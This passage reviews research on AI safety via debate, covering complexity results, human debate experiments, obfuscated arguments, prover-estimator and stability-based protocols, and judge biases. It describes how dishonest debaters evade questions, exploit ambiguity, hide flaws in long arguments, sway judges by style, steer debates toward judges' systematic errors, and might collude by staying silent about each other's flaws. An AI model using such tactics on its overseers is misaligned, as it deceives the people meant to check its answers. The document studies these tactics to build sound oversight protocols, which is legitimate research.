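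Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic always gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it always spoke last. But both were also true of DeepMind's debates with a single critique, where the standard judge remained reliable. The studies differed more clearly in the length of critiques, which could run to more than 500 words in Wells and colleagues' debates but no more than 150 in DeepMind's. The judges also differed, and DeepMind's standard judge could reason at length before voting. Wells and colleagues reported only one training run for each version of the game, so chance could also explain some of the difference in results. Repeating their debates with a 150-word limit on critiques would directly test the effect of length.

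## Can a debater win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find?

Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a debater can win by breaking the argument for a false claim into so many plausible steps that an opponent can't tell which one is wrong, even knowing that the claim is false. Researchers found this by testing debate with people, after a theorem had given them reason to hope that honest replies would win. Newer rules can prevent it, but they also reject some correct arguments.

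### Why honest replies should win in theory

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that can make only quick checks. Its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, which computer scientists call polynomial time. The problems this judge can settle depend on how many statements it hears:

| Statements | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems |
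|---|---|---|
| None | The judge accepts the claim unaided | P |
| One | The proposer can make a statement that the judge accepts | NP |
| Two | The proposer can make a statement that the judge accepts whatever the critic replies | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | The proposer can win however the critic replies at each turn | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time. According to the theorem, every such problem has a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right verdict if both debaters play perfectly.

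For example, suppose a dishonest proposer claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The proposer must split this total between the numbers below 500,000 and the rest. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of the proposer's two figures must be wrong. The critic names a wrong half, the proposer splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime. The full argument branches into a million numbers, but each reply picks one branch, so the judge has to check only one number and some addition along the way.

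The critic has the harder job, because to name the wrong half it has to know how many primes there are among half a million numbers. A computer can do this, but not for numbers with hundreds of digits. The theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that every claim in the debate is short enough to read.

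Later work confirmed that a judge can decide a debate correctly while reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For problems that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log(*s*) + 3 bits. For a circuit of a million gates, that is about 23 bits, using base-2 logarithms.

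The judge can't do much better than this, because when a problem's answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read a number of bits proportional to log(*n*), where *n* is the length of the input. Nobody is likely to prove soon that easy problems need many more, since even a proof that some problem in P needs log(*n*) + 6 bits would establish new limits on what small circuits can compute, a central open question in computer science. But debate query complexity doesn't count the work the debaters must do to find the right reply.

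### Evasion in debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether honest debaters have this advantage in practice. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people who stood in for expert AI systems. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

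The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, because they thought honesty should have an obvious advantage rather than one that only statistics could detect. Free debates fell short of this, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour and could question the debaters. The team mostly debated among themselves, looking for tricks that worked and changing the rules to stop them, so their results show what dishonest debaters can do but not how often each trick would succeed.

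The simplest trick was to evade questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied. The dishonest side pretended not to understand, then asked a question of its own. Judges lost track of which questions the debaters had answered.

The team responded by dividing debates into rounds:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
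2. Each objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each concedes or challenges the objections it has received.
4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections and nothing else.
5. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

Under these rules, a debater can't escape a question by changing the subject, and both sides have to make a positive case. In the free debates, a dishonest debater could gain control by dividing up the problem in a misleading way, even if every claim it then made was true, and the honest debater could then only attack.

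The rules leave the judge unsure how to interpret a concession. A debater with only a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better chance of success, even a bad one. Its opponent may concede a bad objection if contesting it looks riskier than conceding and continuing the debate. The team also told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, so that a single proven lie would decide the debate. This makes judging easier, but in training it might give a debater no reward for becoming slightly less dishonest.

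### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The new rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem, because each round drops much of the context and 250 characters leave little room for definitions. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but that needn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make the water spill, but no such increase occurs. When the honest debater attacked either step of the argument, the dishonest debater could switch to the meaning that made that step true.

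To stop this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and then has a good reply to each possible response:

- If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from more displacement to spilt water.
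- If it says yes, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If it gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. In theory, it lets debate solve a larger class of problems, called NEXP. The debaters can argue about something too big to describe to the judge, because the questioning commits them in advance to every detail of it.

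Developers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, so in the human debates, a debater who changed the meaning of a claim had to go back to the point where they made it and replay the debate from there. This relied on some good faith. A dishonest debater can also try to give answers too vague to hold against it, but the judge should then refuse to let it rely on the disputed claim.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never converge. A dishonest debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own earlier copies, even though all of them are the same model. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which a pair loses if its members choose different moves. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium for training to reach.

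Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list further rules that they had added by the end of 2020:

| Trick | Rule |
|---|---|
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | Each round includes the question of which answer its claims support, and the debaters can choose to argue about that |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next topic, and the debate ends if neither will pay |
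| Overstating confidence | The score depends on how accurate each stated probability was |
| Relying on two claims that can't both be true, when the opponent doesn't know which is false | The opponent can say how likely one claim is if the other is true |

The rule about confidence is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply prefers whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score reverses this, because it gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The honest debater's expected score is:

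0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 = −0.10

The dishonest debater's is −0.18, because its rare mistakes reduce that figure so much. But somebody eventually has to find out whether the claim was true.

### A hundred steps and one hidden mistake

Barnes ran into a harder problem when she played both sides in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

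Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose a proposer supports a false conclusion with a hundred steps, all of which have to be true. Exactly one is false. The critic has separate evidence that the conclusion is false, so it knows there is a mistake somewhere. But neither debater knows where, so each step looks 99% likely to be true. The critic has four possible replies:

- It can attack one step. The judge will find that step true 99 times out of 100, and the proposer will win. If each step itself depends on a hundred smaller ones, the critic's chance of picking the false one falls to 1 in 10,000.
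- It can attack the inference. This fails because the conclusion really would follow if all the steps were true.
- It can attack the conclusion with its separate evidence. The proposer replies that this evidence must contain a mistake too, though it can't say where, and the judge is left with two arguments that contradict each other.
- It can admit that it doesn't know where the mistake is, and say that a 1% doubt about each of a hundred steps is too much. This is a reasonable thing to say, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument with a hundred steps.

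The judge can't tell whether the argument is correct by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If the doubts were independent, the chance that all hundred steps were true would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, but the real figure is zero for the false argument and 100% for a correct one. The judge could check steps at random, but would need to check 50 of them to have an even chance of finding the false one.

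Arguments whose flaw nobody can find are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks any statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong. So exactly one of them is wrong, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The proposer can then split each claim in two the same way. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 claims, only one of which is false, and each looks 99.2% likely to be true.

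A well-known example uses a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest proposer claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but a critic who could tell which would be partway to breaking a widely used code. Splitting a claim this way did no harm when the debaters were counting primes, because under the theorem the critic could do any calculation it needed.

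Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the argument about factors looks so different from an honest proof. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. The honest arguments in physics were also long, with around 30 claims before the debaters had expanded even half of the tree. In one of these trees, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably too much to ask.

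A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but expected that the reasons for thinking an argument was obfuscated might be hard to defend in a debate. For example, a physicist may feel from experience that an approach to a problem will get messy, but be unable to prove it to a layperson. She also said her team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

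Once debaters have limited computing power, debate can reliably settle far fewer problems. In the complexity analogy, the class of problems shrinks from PSPACE to MA, where the debater has to write out a complete proof for the judge to check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either sort.

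### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposed a way for an honest debater with limited computing power to win. The proposer has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A critic with similar computing power can read all of it, find the false step and show it to the judge. In the cryptography example, the dishonest proposer would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which it can't do.

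The drawback is that the argument can become very long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare the method to making a programmer document how and why every piece of a program works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If a claim is split into a hundred steps, each of those into a hundred more, and each of those into a hundred again, the proposer has to write out a million final steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI may reach an answer by its own short calculation while the version people can follow is far too long to produce.

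### Making the proposer find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the short path through the tree but reverses the burden of finding a mistake. The critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is. The proposer, called the prover, has to show where these estimates are wrong. The protocol, on which the safety case by Buhl and colleagues also draws, works like this:

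1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic states the probability that the answer is "yes". The proposer earns a small reward that depends on how far the critic agrees with it.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. It can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
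4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. An agreed rule, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true", turns the result into a verdict on the claim, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. If the verdict is higher or lower than the critic's earlier probability, as the proposer predicted, the proposer gains the difference and the critic loses it. If the proposer predicted the wrong direction, it pays the critic.
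5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to the second step with higher stakes.
6. When the claims are simple enough, human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the false argument with a hundred steps, the critic says that the conclusion has no chance of being true, that exactly one step is false, and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, so the proposer gains nothing from the draw. The proposer then has to pick a step where the critic is badly wrong. It will almost certainly pick a true step, to which the critic gave a probability of 99%, so it gains only 0.01 times the stake even though nobody has found the false step.

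A dishonest critic can give the same estimates when all hundred steps are true, and the honest proposer then also gains only 0.01 times the stake. The protocol can't distinguish these two cases, so it rejects both arguments. An honest proposer therefore needs an argument that small doubts about the subclaims can't overturn.

### Arguments that small doubts can't overturn

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the mistakes can be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the probability that the verdict changes is at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means the argument is robust.

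Suppose a proposer says that a drug works because most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, but if only 50 do, one wrong study is enough.

| Argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance of overturning it if each subclaim has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | About 4 | At most about 4% |
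| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 50 | Up to 50% |
| A proof with a hundred steps | 1 | 100 | Up to 100% |

A dishonest critic can't undermine the 66-study case without getting caught. To make the majority fail every time, it has to claim that 17 of the studies are wrong, and even if it spreads the doubt evenly, it must give each study a 26% chance of being wrong. The proposer picks any of the 66, the judge confirms it, and the proposer gains 0.26 times the stake. If the critic instead gives honest estimates for the studies, they contradict its earlier claim that the drug doesn't work, and the proposer gains the whole stake at once. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round so that catching the critic late makes up for earlier losses.

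Proposers can sometimes make a fragile argument more stable. For example, the claim that a program works may depend on every line, and a reviewer can seldom say where a bug is. But the reviewer can say where bugs are likely, and the programmer can add overlapping tests so that the argument no longer depends on any single test.

Even without stability, an honest critic can beat a dishonest proposer on average over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard stability as a natural requirement where human judgement is imprecise. They suggest debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this protocol for the rest.

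The guarantee requires a lot of computing power, however. The bound on the critic's size contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, and with a hundred it has 91 digits, so a proposer would have to spread a hundred steps over several rounds. The proof also shows only that a suitable critic exists. Its method for constructing one needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The theorem was also hard to state correctly. An earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

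### Rejecting fragile arguments outright

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates ρ for this argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the result, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

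If the proposer falsely claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Picking one of the 66 at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the debate has three levels like this, each attempt has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and about 300 attempts would catch it with 99% probability. Checking the whole tree would take almost a million judgements.

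The critic only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the studies. It doesn't need to know which study is wrong or estimate any probabilities. This also makes the guarantee stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for each question separately instead of on average, and the critic's best strategy doesn't depend on how the proposer cheats. In prover-estimator debate, developers have to fit the critic to a particular proposer.

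Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better if debaters and judges can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. For an argument with *d* levels whose final claims are all different, any method that reaches the right verdict 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements. With three levels, that is 58 judgements if ρ is 4 and 900,000 if ρ is 100. Debate query complexity is much lower because it counts only what the judge reads once the debaters have found the disputed point. The new bound includes the human judgements that an honest critic needs to find that point.

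A protocol could avoid this limit by using some knowledge of how people judge, rather than treating each judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues note that similar methods work for computer programs, but they find it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind a person's judgement.

Neither protocol has experimental support yet. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is purely theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. The experiments with trained critics described earlier don't test either protocol, because those critics wrote objections to fairly short solutions instead of estimating probabilities for the parts of a long argument. To test the protocols, researchers would need questions on which a dishonest proposer can hide a flaw from a critic of equal ability.

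### Debate without breaking claims down

All these protocols assume that debaters can divide hard claims into ones a person can judge, an idea known as factored cognition. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argues for debate without relying on this assumption. He assumes instead that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has its own defeater. The judge scores each reply immediately, as if nobody were going to answer it. If a reply seems to defeat the previous statement, the debater who made it gains one point and the other side loses two. A debater can concede at any time.

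In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 note. One AI recommends buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for colleagues instead. When the first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts, the second concedes.

The penalty is larger than the reward so that a debater with no honest replies left does better by conceding than by lying. If it lies, the opponent will expose the lie unless the debate happens to stop first, which has a 10% chance. Lying therefore earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average with a one-point penalty, which is better than conceding, but loses 0.8 points on average with a two-point penalty.

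The scores no longer add up to zero. This worried Vojtech Kovařík, who had analysed debate in a similar way and argued that debaters might then gain by keeping quiet about each other's flaws. Demski agreed that this could happen if the debaters weren't already honest.

Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection. If a clever debater can find a convincing reply to any argument, true or false, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. The proposer could lie and the critic would concede, because an honest objection might earn the critic one point and then lose two. Under these conditions, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome. Demski admitted that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring, and hoped instead that dishonest replies are harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

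Shah also conceded a point. He had claimed that Demski's assumption amounted to factored cognition, because it implied that every correct answer had a tree of claims a person could verify. Demski asked what Plato ate two days before he met Socrates. That question has a true answer, but no argument could establish it now. Shah agreed that debate couldn't find that answer and that he had been using "correct" in a narrower sense.

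They also discussed a debater who defends 2 + 2 = 5 with an endless argument and never says which of the opponent's steps is wrong. Shah's argument that an honest debater wins works only if the rules force each side to answer the other's specific claims.

The false argument with a hundred steps shows that Demski's assumption isn't enough. One step is false, so a defeater exists, but no debater can find it. The protocol of Li and colleagues lets the critic reply instead that the whole argument would fail if any single step did. This reply attacks the inference, so the critic can make it without knowing where the mistake is, but it works just as well against a correct proof.

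## When does the judge go wrong although a good reply is available?

A judge can pick the wrong side even when a good reply is available, whereas an obfuscated argument wins because the critic can't find one. The style of an argument, the order of the speeches or prior beliefs may sway the judge. Such mistakes do the most damage when they are systematic, because a debater can learn in training to cause them.

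### Style in detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can change people's verdicts when the facts stay the same. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story, and the debaters could use only facts from it. Each debater described the case, made its accusation, and then gave a rebuttal.

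Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 debates in all. In the altered debates, one side argued at greater length, used technical language, reasoned fallaciously or built its later speeches around the facts it had presented first. This side accused the culprit in half of the altered debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and decided who was guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

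On average, the altered style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, since only 72 to 76 people judged each style.

The average conceals a difference between the two speakers:

| Who used the altered style | Judges | Share who chose the first speaker |
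|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two rows. But compared with the ordinary debates, the first speaker gained nothing from the altered style, while the second gained 21 points. Liu and colleagues' statistical model assumes that style helps both speakers about equally, so its estimate for the first row is 61% rather than the observed 70.8%. The observed share may be too high by chance, because only 72 people judged the ordinary debates. If it is accurate, the altered style helped only the second speaker, who was otherwise losing.

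Liu and colleagues also tested each altered debate on six AI models before showing it to people. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it, and regenerated any that failed. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of these styles in unscreened debates. But training also selects for whatever wins verdicts, using the judge who will actually decide, so a trained debater could learn something more effective.

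A more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and kept the opponent's speeches from the ordinary debate. The opponent therefore couldn't point out, as a critic in a real debate could, that a technical term added nothing or that a conclusion didn't follow. The experiment is good evidence that judges often miss such flaws by themselves, but it can't show whether they would still miss them after a reply.

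The longer speeches also contained another reason and the facts supporting it, so a judge who moved towards the longer side may have been responding to the extra evidence rather than the length. Limits like the ones DeepMind put on critiques would have removed this advantage in either case.

Few judges recognised the altered style. After the verdict, 55% of those who had read an altered debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% could say which side had used the altered style. The judges who identified it had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, but they were no more accurate about who was guilty. Recognising the style may have protected them, or having already decided against a side may have made them quicker to call it biased. Judges who said they were familiar with the type of bias in their debate followed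 it just as often, which suggests that teaching judges lists of fallacies may not protect them.

### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference was larger in the ordinary debates, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a substantial effect of order, but it could come from the stories themselves, because the debater with the true answer always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two.

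Among the judges who explained their reasoning, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it spoke second. In one of the last two, the cause may have been an innocent suspect who looked guilty rather than the speaking order. The AI models used for screening did not show this pattern on the same stories. In the ordinary debates, they chose the true side in 8 of 12 verdicts when it spoke second and 5 of 12 when it spoke first. Earlier evidence about order is also mixed. The AI judge in the debates about contested questions usually favoured the second speaker.

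Across both orders, people judged only about 51% of the ordinary debates correctly, which is no better than guessing. They had access to a rebuttal from the true side in every debate. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so we can't tell whether the speeches helped.

Of the 56 judges who said they relied mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons, such as who had the opportunity to commit the crime. Nearly all of this advantage comes from one story, in which a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The culprit's heels left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a suit with large pockets. In this story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 others. But the heel marks were the clue that solved the case, so a judge who cited them had more or less found the answer.

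In a story about a missing football player, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, at 63% against 76%. Only three judges cited physical evidence in the two hardest stories. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to it but acknowledge that their results don't show this would help. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges against the altered styles, as those who did so sided with the altered side 69% of the time.

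### What the judge believed beforehand

A judge may also fail to accept a good reply because it contradicts something the judge already believes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments on this with 507 people. The research team includes many of the people who ran the earlier study of debaters' own beliefs. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of those found in living things.

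Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or haven't built working supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers aimed for about half of the participants to start with the false general belief.

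In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, the debater defending the true statement said that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The first debater's evidence was sound and decisive, but participants had agreed not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

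The results for debate and consultancy were as follows, with the numbers of people worked out from the published percentages:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Correct beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% to 68% | 57% to 73% |

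The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate was statistically significant. But the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so random changes of mind could have moved them towards 50%. With 92 judges, the difference between the final 57.6% and 50% could be due to chance. So could the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy. The consultancy group also began ten points higher, which left it less room to improve.

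The fourth and fifth rows are better evidence that debate helped. If judges had changed their minds at random, those who started out right would have switched as often as those who started out wrong. In debate, 35% of the judges who started out wrong switched, compared with only 11% of those who started out right. In consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%, so switching had little to do with whether the judge started out right. The consultant also made judges more confident.

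Debate didn't fully overcome the false beliefs. Among judges who started with the false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. Among those who started with the true one, it rose from 62% to 70%. The benefit was less certain when the researchers asked after the debate about a related subject rather than the one debated. Judges then scored 58.4%, with an interval from 49% to 67%. Judges who had been less confident beforehand gained only about four points more, which could also be due to chance.

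Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had asked a similar question about factual claims on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people hold stronger views. They recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs, and also found that debate improved on consultancy. Their judges gained less than those in the newer study, but had been more accurate to begin with. The smaller gain could mean that strong beliefs are harder to correct, or only that there were fewer mistakes to correct. Comparing the two studies can't settle this, because the topics, the judges and their starting accuracy all differ.

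Judges' prior knowledge can distort results in the other direction. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. It concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the gain from 41.3% to 57.6%, because those judges did worse than chance before the debate.

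### AI judges with false beliefs

Before the debate, the five commercial models used as judges were already 85% to 93% accurate on the science questions. That left few errors for debate to correct, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

To study how debate affects mistaken AI judges, the researchers instructed some judges to hold the true general belief and others to hold the false one. Debate moved some judges further towards the belief they had been given. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. These changes were small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly, with its accuracy falling from 17% to 6% with the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 4% to 20%.

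Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% for judges with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% for those with the false belief. The consultant argued for the true and false statements equally often, so a judge that tended to believe the consultant would move towards 50% from either direction. In a debate, one side always argues for what a biased judge already believes, so the judge can agree with that side.

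These judges were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. It is therefore hard to tell whether a judge that ignored a good reply was resistant to argument or was putting the first instruction ahead of the second. Rahman and colleagues also assigned beliefs to AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that the judges given personas in that study did better than both people and AI judges without personas.

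### Why systematic mistakes are worse than random ones

Suppose judges answer 99% of simple questions correctly. If their errors are random, a critic who points to the false step in an argument will win 99 times in 100. But if the errors are all on questions about conditional probability, which every judge gets wrong, a dishonest proposer can build its argument so that the false step is one of these questions. The judge will then rule against the critic every time, even though the critic finds the false step and gives the right reply.

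In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata consider debates that move from a claim to its subclaims. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that what matters is how the judge does on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, rather than on average. None of the experiments with people measured this, because the debaters had to defend assigned statements and couldn't look for the judges' weak points.

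*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch and leaves mostly those they are least likely to notice. A judge's error rate before the debaters are trained may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on their arguments after training.

### Letting the critic overrule people

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a rule for cases where people make a limited number of mistakes but nobody knows which answers are wrong. His assumption is that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, measured over some distribution of questions μ. The critic then receives a limited right to overrule them:

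1. The critic chooses a set of questions on which it will reject the human answer. Write R(x) = 1 if question x is in this set.
2. The set must be small: the probability that R(x) = 1, for a question x drawn from μ, can be at most ε.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a question in the set, the critic can replace the human answer with any answer it likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that still holds despite errors on an ε-fraction of questions. In the earlier example of a drug supported by 66 of 99 studies, suppose each study is one question, all count equally and ε is 10%. The critic can overrule nine judgements, which still leaves the proposer a majority of 57. If only 50 studies support the drug, the critic can remove the majority by overruling one. As with the protocols that require stability, making the debate safe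 means that some correct arguments lose.

The rule depends on which questions the 10% refers to. It could refer to the questions people normally answer, but trained debaters may steer nearly every debate towards unusual questions, all of which could be among the small fraction that people get wrong. In the example about conditional probability, people would be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and on all the questions that decide debates. The 10% could instead refer to the questions that trained debaters raise. Developers can observe those questions, but would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

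The critic's set of rejected questions is also too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start, as in cross-examination, and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The developers would restore the copy before each question so that its answers stay consistent, and test it on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy would have to anticipate a great deal before the debate began, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this. He is also unsure how much of the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

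In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could find the right value of ε, since many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. He also doubted that important arguments would still work under the rule. Suppose a debate is about one computer program, and a perfect source can determine whether any program eventually stops. Only a tiny fraction of the source's answers would be relevant to that program, so the critic could overrule all of them and stay within its limit. Someone replied that ε could be estimated by spending more money and expertise on a sample of answers. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, but this would base the limit on what keeps the system useful rather than on how often people are wrong.

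Nobody has tested Irving's rule with people or language models.

### Several judges instead of one

Researchers have tested juries. Voting helps if judges make different mistakes and harms if they make the same ones. When three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability:

3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>

If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a jury of three and 71% of the time in a jury of seven. If each juror's chance is 45%, these figures are 42.5% and 39%. A larger jury is therefore more likely than a smaller one to be wrong on a question that misleads most people.

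*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares several kinds of panel. The percentages are for the panel's decision in the rows with voting and for individual members in the rows with discussion.

| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
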